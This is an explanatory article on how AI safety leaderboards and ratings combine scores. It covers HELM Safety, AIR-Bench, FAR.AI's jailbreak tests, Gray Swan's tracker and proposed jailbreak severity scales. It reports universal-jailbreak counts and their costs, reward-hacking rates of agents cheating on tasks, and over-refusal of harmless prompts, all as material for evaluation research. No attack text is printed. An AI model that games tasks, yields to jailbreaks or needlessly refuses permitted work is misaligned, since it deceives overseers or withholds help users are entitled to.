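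Grading each model by its worst category would make this problem much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro would come last because of its zero on BBQ, which is probably due to a technical fault. Without BBQ, Gemini's lowest score is 0.75, and GLM 5.1 and Mistral Large come last with 0.46 and 0.47. Anyone using such a rule therefore has to check the lowest score before relying on it. With an average, one faulty test can change the grade by at most a fifth of the scale.

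Missing judgments can also make a model look safer than it is. Kaiyom and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge responses to HarmBench prompts from a weaker model, DBRX Instruct. Claude produced a usable judgment for only 72.8% of the responses, partly because it often refused to grade harmful text. Averaging only the judged responses would have left out many of the worst ones. GPT-4o judged all of them and Llama 3.1 405B judged 99.8%, which is partly why HELM uses those two.

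### Caution and helpfulness in the same mean

A model can fail XSTest by complying with a harmful prompt or by refusing a harmless one, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a software process. Needless refusals make a model less useful, but they are a different problem from helping someone commit fraud. HELM combines both kinds of failure in the XSTest score and then averages that score with four others.

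Including XSTest makes it only slightly harder for developers to raise their average by training a model to refuse everything. Suppose half the XSTest prompts are harmless, and a model answers every BBQ question correctly but refuses every other request. The model would be useless as a chatbot, but it would score 1 on four datasets and 0.5 on XSTest. Its average would be 0.90, higher than the published averages of five of the eight models in the May 2026 table.

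A combined score reveals little about how a model fails. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, as one would expect of a model that refuses almost everything. But a model that refused everything would easily pass SimpleSafetyTests, where GLM 5.1 scored 0.81, the lowest of the eight models. One would have to read the individual responses to tell whether GLM 5.1 is too cautious, too compliant or affected by a fault in the testing.

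There is also less reason now to keep HELM's four judged datasets as they are. Kaiyom and colleagues already saw signs that the best models were close to the maximum score, and they warned that HELM Safety cannot establish that a model is safe. Stanford AIMS now labels all four datasets as saturated in its catalogue. Most of the average in such a benchmark comes from datasets that nearly every model passes, which do not help tell models apart.

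### AIR-Bench: 314 kinds of risk

HELM also hosts a leaderboard for AIR-Bench, whose designers began with categories of risk rather than with existing datasets. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) derives these categories from government regulations and AI companies' policies, and arranges them in four levels:

| Level | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 4 (most specific) | 314 |

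The four broadest categories are system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks; content safety risks, such as child sexual abuse material; societal risks, such as surveillance; and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of the 314 specific risks.

A language model scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1. The refusal rate is the percentage of responses that score 1, so a response scored 0.5 counts as a failure. If 60% of a tested model's responses score 1, 30% score 0.5 and 10% score 0, its mean score is 0.75 but its refusal rate is 60%. HELM changed the leaderboard's main score to the refusal rate in 2024, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*.

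How much an average can hide depends on the level at which results are averaged. Never refusing requests for one of the 314 specific risks would lower a model's overall average by only about 0.3 percentage points if all 5,694 responses counted equally. In the original tests, overall refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and even the best models refused much more reliably in some categories than in others.

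The AIR-Bench averages on the leaderboard seem to be unweighted means of the scores for the four broadest categories, rather than refusal rates calculated across all prompts at once. The Future of Life Institute listed scores for eight models in November 2025, and all eight averages match this method, allowing for rounding. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 0.28, 0.54, 0.51 and 0.59, and its average was 0.48. Each prompt in a broad category with few prompts therefore affects the average more than a prompt in a category with many.

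Grok 4 scored much lower on AIR-Bench than on HELM Safety, with an average of 0.40 compared with 0.84. Its lowest category score on AIR-Bench was 0.30. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 on AIR-Bench, and its lowest category score was 0.83. The gap between the two models on AIR-Bench was 0.53 whether measured by average or by lowest category score.

On HELM Safety, the same change of rule had quadrupled the gap. On AIR-Bench, by contrast, the average hid little about Grok 4, because its failures were spread across all four categories and it had no high scores to offset the low ones. Seven of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worst on system and operational risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 there and 0.97 on societal risks.

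The May 2026 scores are harder to interpret.

| Model | Published average | Unweighted mean of four categories | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 (content safety) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 (content safety) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.75 (system and operational) |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 (system and operational) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 (system and operational) |
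| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 (system and operational) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 (content safety) |
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.21 (system and operational) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average is lower than all four of its category scores. A weighted average can't be lower than every score in it, so at least one of the five numbers must be wrong or come from a different set of results. The averages for Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large also differ from the unweighted mean by more than rounding can explain. These discrepancies matter beyond the leaderboard because the Future of Life Institute gives these figures to the experts who grade the companies.

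Scoring models by their lowest category changes this ranking more than it changed the HELM Safety ranking in 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 falls from third by unweighted mean to fifth by lowest category, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Max. In the mean, its scores of 0.94 for both societal and legal risks offset its 0.75 for system and operational risks.

GLM 5.1 ranks first under both rules, but AIR-Bench has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on it. GLM 5.1's 0.94 on AIR-Bench therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and its low XSTest score is a reason to check whether it does.

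### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that tries to reward both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists its five components:

- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial

The first four are based on public evaluations. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques.

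The company limited the index to harms that nearly everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its categories include offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. With this narrower scope, a good score on a bias test can't make up for helping with a weapon, as it can on HELM Safety.

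The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless requests about the same types of harm. It combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. Artificial Analysis includes compliance because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

A good compliance rate can still offset a poor refusal rate, by an amount that depends on the weight. If the index is an ordinary weighted mean with a weight of w on refusals, it equals wR + (1 − w)C, where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests and C is the compliance rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores w and one that answers everything scores 1 − w, or 0.7 and 0.3 if w is 0.7. At that weight, a model that refused only 60% of harmful requests but answered every harmless one would score 0.72, slightly more than the model that refused everything.

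Results from *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the underlying evaluations, show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of weights. *FORTRESS* pairs each harmful prompt with a benign version and reports separate scores out of 100 for risk and needless refusals. Lower is better for both. The last two columns below subtract each score from 100 and combine the results using two illustrative weightings, the first with equal weights and the second with a weight of 0.7 on avoiding risk.

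| Model | Risk | Needless refusals | Equal weights | 0.7 on avoiding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 45.3 |

With equal weights, o1 is clearly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude overtakes it once the weight on avoiding risk exceeds about 0.69. Whether fewer needless refusals justify a higher risk depends on what the buyer needs the model for, so a children's charity and a security company could reasonably disagree.

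DeepSeek R1's result is more worrying. It had the highest risk score of the four but almost no needless refusals, so weighting the two results equally gives it a respectable-looking 60.9. Scoring each model by the lower of its two results would give R1 21.95 and put o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost level, at 78.3 and 78.2.

Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where a separate filter may block a request. It runs models with downloadable weights locally, without such filters, because a determined user could do the same. The launch charts draw on results for 56 models. A difference in those charts between a proprietary model and an open one may reflect the filter as much as the model's training.

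## How do trustworthiness leaderboards combine their dimensions?

AILuminate and most of HELM Safety measure how acceptable a model's answers are, so their components share a scale. Leaderboards for "trustworthiness" combine qualities that researchers measure in very different ways. *DecodingTrust* (2023), one of the earliest benchmarks of this kind, covers eight:

- toxicity, or how offensive the model's text gets
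- stereotype bias, or how often it agrees with stereotypes
- adversarial robustness, or accuracy on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it
- out-of-distribution robustness, or accuracy on unfamiliar styles and recent facts
- robustness to misleading examples in the prompt
- privacy, or how rarely it leaks personal information
- machine ethics, or how well it recognizes immoral actions
- fairness, or how similar its predictions are for different groups of people

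Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *TrustLLM*, reviewed 600 papers and chose a different set of eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They test only the first six because the last two are hard to benchmark. Safety would be only one part of an overall average, so a model's high truthfulness score could offset a low safety score for helping with harmful requests.

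### Putting unlike scores on one scale

TrustLLM's *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* lists the metric for each of its tasks. These six have little in common:

| Task | Metric | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | Refusal rate | Higher |
| Avoiding exaggerated caution | Refusal rate | Lower |
| Toxicity | Toxicity value | Lower |
| Keeping its opinion when the user disagrees | Percentage change | Lower |
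| Agreeing with people about private information | Correlation, from −1 to 1 | Higher |
| Predicting salaries without bias | p-value | Higher |

Before averaging such results, a publisher has to reverse those where low is good and put them all on the same scale. The choice of scale works like a weight. A common method, min–max rescaling, sets the worst model's score to 0 and the best model's to 1:

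rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Whether a leaderboard averages raw scores or rescales them first, its choice affects how much each test counts. On one of TrustLLM's robustness tests, models' scores ranged from 88% to 97.64%, and on another from 0.4% to over 80%. In an average of the raw percentages, the gap between the best and worst models on the second test would count about eight times as much as the gap on the first. Min–max rescaling would make the two gaps equal.

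Min–max scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. The worst model gets 0 even if it did very well, and adding one terrible model raises the rescaled scores of nearly all the others. Some metrics are unsuitable for combining, however they are rescaled. A p-value, for example, depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the bias, so a p-value twice as large doesn't mean half the bias.

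### DecodingTrust and the LLM Safety Leaderboard

*DecodingTrust* uses a separate formula to score each dimension from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The toxicity score is 1 minus the average toxicity of the worst outputs, expressed as a percentage. For privacy, the benchmark combines leak rates from three tests with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The test that uses conversations has a weight of 0.3, so a model that leaked personal information in every conversation but never in the other two tests would still score 70.

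The paper reports the eight scores separately and notes that no model was best at everything. The Secure Learning Lab, a university research group, built the LLM Safety Leaderboard on the paper's benchmark. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* compares the leaderboard's scoring method to that of another leaderboard, which ranks the model with the highest average first. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, also reports that the LLM Safety Leaderboard sorts models by their average, and objects that an average ignores what a particular user cares about.

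The table shows the 2023 results for three of the eight models, followed by overall results under several rules. These models are long out of date, but their scores show how much the overall result depends on the rule.

| | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
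| Robustness to misleading examples | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| **Unweighted mean** | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 67.5 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| **Lowest score** | 40.6 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| **Unweighted mean without fairness** | 71.1 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| **Unweighted mean after min–max rescaling** | 71.5 | 67.1 | 64.3 |

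Llama 2 ranks first on the plain average despite having the lowest machine ethics score of the three models. GPT-3.5 ranks first under the harmonic mean and the worst-category rule. The harmonic mean changes the winner here because some scores are very low.

Llama 2's lead also depends on its perfect fairness score, and without this dimension GPT-3.5 would overtake it. The fairness formula subtracts the average gap between groups from 1, so a model that makes the same prediction about everybody scores 100, even if the prediction is useless. *DecodingTrust* warns that a higher fairness score comes with a lower ability to predict. Four of the eight models scored 100.

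Averaging the dimensions also implicitly weights each topic by the number of dimensions that cover it. Three of the eight dimensions measure robustness, so it counts for three eighths of the average. Merging those three into one would widen Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 from 5.5 points to 12.6.

High and low scores also offset each other within a dimension. GPT-4's toxicity score of 41 combines scores of 62 to 89 under ordinary instructions with scores of 5 to 9 under instructions designed to provoke toxic text. Llama 2 scored at least 74 under both kinds of instructions.

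Steinle's reported average of 71.5 for Llama 2 matches the result of min–max rescaling. That rescaling doesn't change the order of these three models, but it would make a worst-category rule much harsher. GPT-4 had the lowest fairness score of the eight models, so its 63.7 becomes 0, which would also be its overall score under a worst-category rule.

### TrustLLM ranks models task by task

Sun and colleagues don't combine their results into an overall score. Their ranking card gives the ranks of the top eight of 16 models on each of 31 tasks. A reader can't tell whether a model outside the top eight came ninth or last. Ranks also don't show how far apart the models are, so a reader who added them up would treat a narrow win and a large one alike.

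The separate ranks show conflicts that an average would hide. The largest Llama 2 model ranked first at resisting jailbreaks and second at refusing misuse, but outside the top eight at avoiding exaggerated caution. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of harmless prompts. Koala-13b ranked second at avoiding exaggerated caution, but outside the top eight for jailbreaks, misuse and toxicity.

Steinle calculated averages from a later set of TrustLLM results with 21 models. Koala-13b scored higher on the safety dimension than the largest Llama 2 model (60.1 versus 58.6), although it was worse at refusing harmful requests.

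### Enkrypt AI's rating

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security tools, gives models a rating from 0 to 5. It runs five sets of attacks, covering bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). All five use the same unit, the percentage of attacks that succeed, and the company averages them into a risk score, R. A risk of 0 gives a rating of 5, a risk of 25 gives 3 and a risk of 62.5 gives 0. These three points lie on a straight line:

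rating = 5 − 0.08R

Converting risk to a rating doesn't change the ranking or how far one result can offset another. A model that fails every CBRN attack but resists all the others has a risk of 20 and a rating of 3.4, which is higher than the 3.0 given to a model that fails 25% of the attacks in every set.

Enkrypt AI also calculates a weighted score based on a top-ten list of security risks for language models from OWASP, a software security organization. The first risk on the list has a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1. Each test gets the total weight of the risks it relates to:

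| Test | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 18 | 27.7% |
| Bias | 17 | 26.2% |
| Harmful content | 10 | 15.4% |
| Toxicity | 10 | 15.4% |
| CBRN | 10 | 15.4% |

Bias has more weight than CBRN weapons because it matches two entries on the list, not because anyone judged it more dangerous. Under this rule, complete failure on CBRN adds 15.4 points to the risk score, compared with 20 in the plain average.

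A third figure, "Performance vs Risk", is a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, divided by its risk. A higher MMLU score can therefore offset a higher risk, so a model with an MMLU score of 80 and a risk of 20 gets the same result as one with a score of 40 and a risk of 10.

### A B grade with a failing score

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models. It describes four dimensions (human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions) but lists three scores for each model. The overall score is the equally weighted average of those three scores. At least 80 is an A, 65 to 79 a B, 50 to 64 a C, and anything lower a D.

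Four models have a B although one of their scores is in the D range:

| Model | Three scores | Overall | Grade if the lowest score decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48, 96, 68 | 71 (B) | D |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 49, 99, 65 | 71 (B) | D |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49, 93, 68 | 70 (B) | D |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48, 87, 64 | 66 (B) | D |

EuroSafeAI awards one A, 15 Bs and one C. If each model's grade depended only on its lowest dimension score, there would be no As, two Bs, 11 Cs and four Ds. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, the only model with a published C, has a lowest score of 50, which is higher than the lowest score of any of the four models in the table.

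With equal weights, even a model that scored 0 on one dimension and 100 on the other two would average 67 and get a B. EuroSafeAI calls its data preliminary, so individual grades may change, but revised scores wouldn't fix this weakness in the rule.

### Libra-Leaderboard measures the distance from perfection

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, combine only two scores, one for safety (x) and one for capability (y). They wanted a rule that rewards balance, so they measure how far a model is from a perfect score on both:

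overall score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

They rejected the simple average because it ignores imbalance between the two scores. They also rejected the root mean square, √((x² + y²) / 2), under which a model can do well by improving one score at the expense of the other. The table compares both rules with the harmonic mean on hypothetical scores.

| Safety | Capability | Simple average | Root mean square | Libra | Harmonic mean |
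|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

If m is the average of the two scores and d is half the gap between them, the Libra formula simplifies to 1 − √((1 − m)² + d²). The same gap therefore lowers the grade further below the average as the average approaches 1. The harmonic mean equals m − d²/m, so the same gap has less effect as the average rises. Libra's rule is therefore better at showing a weak spot among high scores.

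High capability can still partly offset poor safety. If safety stays at 0.5, raising capability from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the overall score from 0.59 to 0.64. Perfect capability would lift it only to 0.65, compared with 0.75 under the simple average. The two scores are also interchangeable in the formula, so a safe but weak model can get the same overall score as a capable but unsafe one.

Li and colleagues penalize imbalance only between safety and capability. Their safety score is a plain average over 57 datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety score, 0.90, even though it scored only 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its prompt. A perfect score there would have raised its average by about 0.013, so the rule gives developers little reason to fix a single serious safety problem.

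### Sampling many sets of weights

All these rules require the publisher to choose weights for everyone. Steinle proposes preference sampling, which tries thousands of sets of weights and counts how often each model wins:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Calculate each model's weighted mean.
3. Record the model with the highest result as the winner.
4. Repeat, and score each model by the percentage of draws it wins.

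The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting per dimension. If every setting is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Raising one setting increases that dimension's average weight, and users can raise it further if they are more confident that the dimension matters. With six dimensions, setting privacy to 10 and the others to 1 gives privacy an average weight of two thirds.

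| Dimension favoured | Winner on TrustLLM | Winner on DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4, 44.8% of draws | Llama 2, 56.3% |
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama 2, 87.7% | Llama 2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open-Assistant, 74.0% | Llama 2, 94.1% |

The two benchmarks rank different models first when no dimension has priority, but they rank the same model first when the user favours robustness or privacy. Knowing this is more useful to a buyer than seeing two conflicting averages.

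Steinle compares the method with plain averaging and with Pareto optimality, which removes a model only if another beats it on every dimension. Pareto optimality kept 11 of TrustLLM's 21 models when Steinle averaged the results within each dimension, and seven of DecodingTrust's eight. In up to 100 million draws, only five of the 11 and four of the seven ever won. Steinle concludes that the others should not count as trustworthy, since only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour them.

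That conclusion is too strong, because choosing by weighted mean can exclude a well-balanced model. Suppose model A scores 95 and 40 on two dimensions, B scores 40 and 95, and C scores 65 and 65. Either A or B has a weighted mean of at least 67.5 whatever the weights, so C never ranks first. But a user who needs at least 60 on both dimensions would have to choose C.

The TrustLLM results show a similar pattern. Baidu's ERNIE had the second-highest average, 75.1, but won 0.0% of the draws. Open-Assistant was 17th of 21 by average and last on both truthfulness and machine ethics, but it won 9.8% of the draws because it was best on fairness. Preference sampling is still a compensatory rule because each draw uses a weighted mean, but the final count includes only first places, however close the second-place model came.

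Steinle acknowledges this problem with runners-up and notes that scores depend on which models are included. For example, GPT-4 might have had more wins on DecodingTrust if GPT-3.5 had been left out. Like any ranking, the percentages don't show whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Which leaderboards are still up to date?

The LLM Safety Leaderboard was still online in November 2025 but was dated 22 November 2024 on the Secure Learning Lab's page. TrustLLM last updated its dataset in March 2024, and its website still lists the original 16 models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes both benchmarks as snapshots in time.

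In September 2025, Enkrypt AI's leaderboard still named Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, as the safest. As of July 2026, Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* documentation page promises regular updates but describes a different risk score, which averages four categories (jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity) and does not list CBRN separately. Two Enkrypt scores may therefore come from different formulas, so it helps to check before comparing them.

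EuroSafeAI has the most recent results, last updated in the first quarter of 2026. Li and colleagues planned to update Libra-Leaderboard every quarter with a new sample of tests and to publish the old ones, but the results in their paper are for models from 2024 and earlier. Replacing the tests regularly also makes cheating harder. *TrustLDM* (2026) warns that benchmarks with fixed test items are highly vulnerable to leaks into training data and to manipulation of the rankings.

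## Which model ratings set a minimum standard or give no overall grade?

Two organizations that test how easily people can misuse AI models do not average results across different hazards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, checks whether a model's safeguards fail in any of five dangerous domains. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a separate result for each test and leaves readers to combine them.

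### FAR.AI counts a failure in any one domain

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2026 on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain has 72 requests. Half of the requests are technical questions reviewed by outside experts, and half are more general but plainly harmful.

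Making these requests directly would show little difference between the models. In the chemical and explosives domains, for example, every model refused almost all the technical requests when asked directly. FAR.AI therefore tries to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks. It used 1,000 random combinations of widely available techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester.

A jailbreak is "universal" if it gets harmful help with at least 75% of the requests in one domain (54 of 72). Timm and colleagues score each domain separately. If they pooled the requests from all domains, a jailbreak that worked on every cyber request and nothing else would have a success rate of 20%, below the cut-off. Under FAR.AI's rule, that jailbreak counts as universal, because an attacker who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care how well the model protects information about explosives.

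A drawback of the cut-off is that a jailbreak that works on 53 requests in each of the five domains doesn't count, even though it gets 265 harmful answers, while one that works on 54 requests in a single domain counts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
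| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI ranks models by the cost in the last column. For the two models without a universal jailbreak, the figure is a statistical lower limit, and the true cost may be much higher.

The total number of universal jailbreaks includes every attack that works in at least one domain, so it can't be lower than the number for the model's weakest domain. Adding a sixth domain in which no attack works wouldn't change the total, whereas in an average, each category without failures makes a failure in another category count for less.

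Good results in some domains can still improve a model's position in the ranking. A model with one weak domain will usually have fewer universal jailbreaks in total than a model that is equally weak in all five, so finding one will cost more. The overall cost can also be higher than the cost in the weakest domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, reports that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find in the cyber domain, less than half the overall cost of $58. Timm and colleagues explain that a jailbreak that works in several domains counts once in each domain's figure but only once in the total. The $24 figure is therefore more relevant to anyone worried mainly about cyberattacks.

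### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the ranking. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The rule is gated, so a developer fails if one such jailbreak works reliably in one domain, much as crossing a single capability threshold triggers the need for safeguards under a frontier safety framework.

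The tester found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. With an average across domains, xAI might have received credit for the improvement in biology, but Grok 4.5 still fails the Minimal Standard.

Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. Timm and colleagues built it from defences that several developers already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. A model that meets it may still be vulnerable to attacks or harms that the standard leaves out. For example, version 1.0 excludes jailbreaks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful.

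Finding no universal jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists, even among the attacks FAR.AI covers. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of attacks that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of those would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The automated judges also miss some successes. A response counts as harmful only if it passes three checks, for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. When Timm and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 600 attempts, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless outcomes but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with only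 about 48, too few for the jailbreak to count.

The errors can't be spread that evenly, since FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But a zero in biology is still weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the judges missed 11.4%, so a gated rule is less strict in biology.

The launch announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would make it a trigger for purchasing decisions. They would first have to make it more precise, because the definition uses the words "reasonable" and "reliably", and the 75% cut-off is part of FAR.AI's test, not the definition. They also have no agreed alternative to adopt. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, says that developers increasingly rely on safeguards of this kind, although there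 is no settled way to judge or compare them.

### Gray Swan publishes results side by side

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 78 models and covers 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, harmful content and bias. Each report lists the model's result on every benchmark it was tested on. The tracker's main page gives no total, grade or pass mark, so a good result on one benchmark can't offset a bad result on another.

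These results are for three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026. For the two weapons benchmarks, the figure is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. "Reward hacking" is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
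| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on every benchmark and Gemini 4 Neon the highest, so a plain average and a worst-category rule rank the three models in the same order. A reader needs an aggregation rule only when one model is better than another on some tests and worse on others. The tracker doesn't provide one, so the reader has to decide, for example, how much extra flattery from a chatbot to accept in exchange for better protection against chemical misuse.

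Readers also have to decide what rate is low enough. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. At Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2%, that would take 11 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker usually needs more than one harmful answer, so these numbers show only why a low success rate per attempt doesn't necessarily mean a low risk.

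A third difficulty is that models have taken different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. The main page lists three results for another recent model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6% for reward hacking, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design). Their average is 22.1%, compared with 6.6% for the three Gemini 4 Neon results in the table. But the two sets share only the reward hacking test, so the averages are weak evidence of which model is safer.

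Even without an overall grade, good results can offset bad ones, because each reported result combines several others. Gray Swan calculates the reward hacking rate as the mean across 25 scenarios. An agent would score 8.0%, the same as Gemini 4 Neon, if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The difference would matter to a company that plans to use an agent for one kind of task.

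Other publishers keep results separate but still produce a ranking. Scale Labs lists FORTRESS scores for both risk and needless refusals but ranks models by risk alone. A model therefore can't make up for giving dangerous help by answering more harmless questions, but one that refused everything would rank first.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* reports an average and a worst case side by side in its results table. Its worst case concerns test conditions rather than hazards, but a publisher could do the same with hazard categories. This would add one column and let readers see at once when a good average hides a bad result.

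### Ratings for jailbreaks rather than models

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, lists three factors: how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

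The rating describes a single weakness rather than the whole model. A model with one severe jailbreak that its developer fixes within a day may be safer than a model with 50 moderate ones that remain unfixed. A publisher that wanted to grade models from these ratings would need another rule for combining them, such as using the rating of the most severe unfixed jailbreak. The grade would also depend on how thoroughly people had tested the model, since an untested model has no known jailbreaks.

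Whether the Forum's rating is gated or compensatory depends on how the three factors are combined. If they were summed, a jailbreak that is very easy to deploy could be rated as severe even if it added little capability. If they were multiplied, a value near zero on any factor would keep the severity low.

Anthropic spelled out a complete rule for a similar scale in mid-2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the company's original proposal to 30 June. The draft applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four factors:

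- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different tasks or targets it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it gets the lowest of five levels, whatever the other factors are. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may then raise that level but not lower it.

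In a gated safety benchmark such as AILuminate version 0.5, one bad result is enough for a bad grade. Under Anthropic's gate, by contrast, one reassuring result is enough for the mildest rating. That makes sense for a single jailbreak, since a technique that gives attackers nothing new does little harm even if everybody knows it. But it makes the assessment of capability gain especially important, and that assessment changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The capability gain would have been high then, because no other tool could find the flaw, but it is zero today because every scanner detects it.

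Above zero, a high score on one factor can make up for low scores on the others. A jailbreak that gives an attacker expert-level help, scoring 4 for capability gain, but scores 0 on the other three factors has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The right to raise the level partly corrects for this. One reason Anthropic lists for using it is an output so dangerous that it alone calls for a response, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

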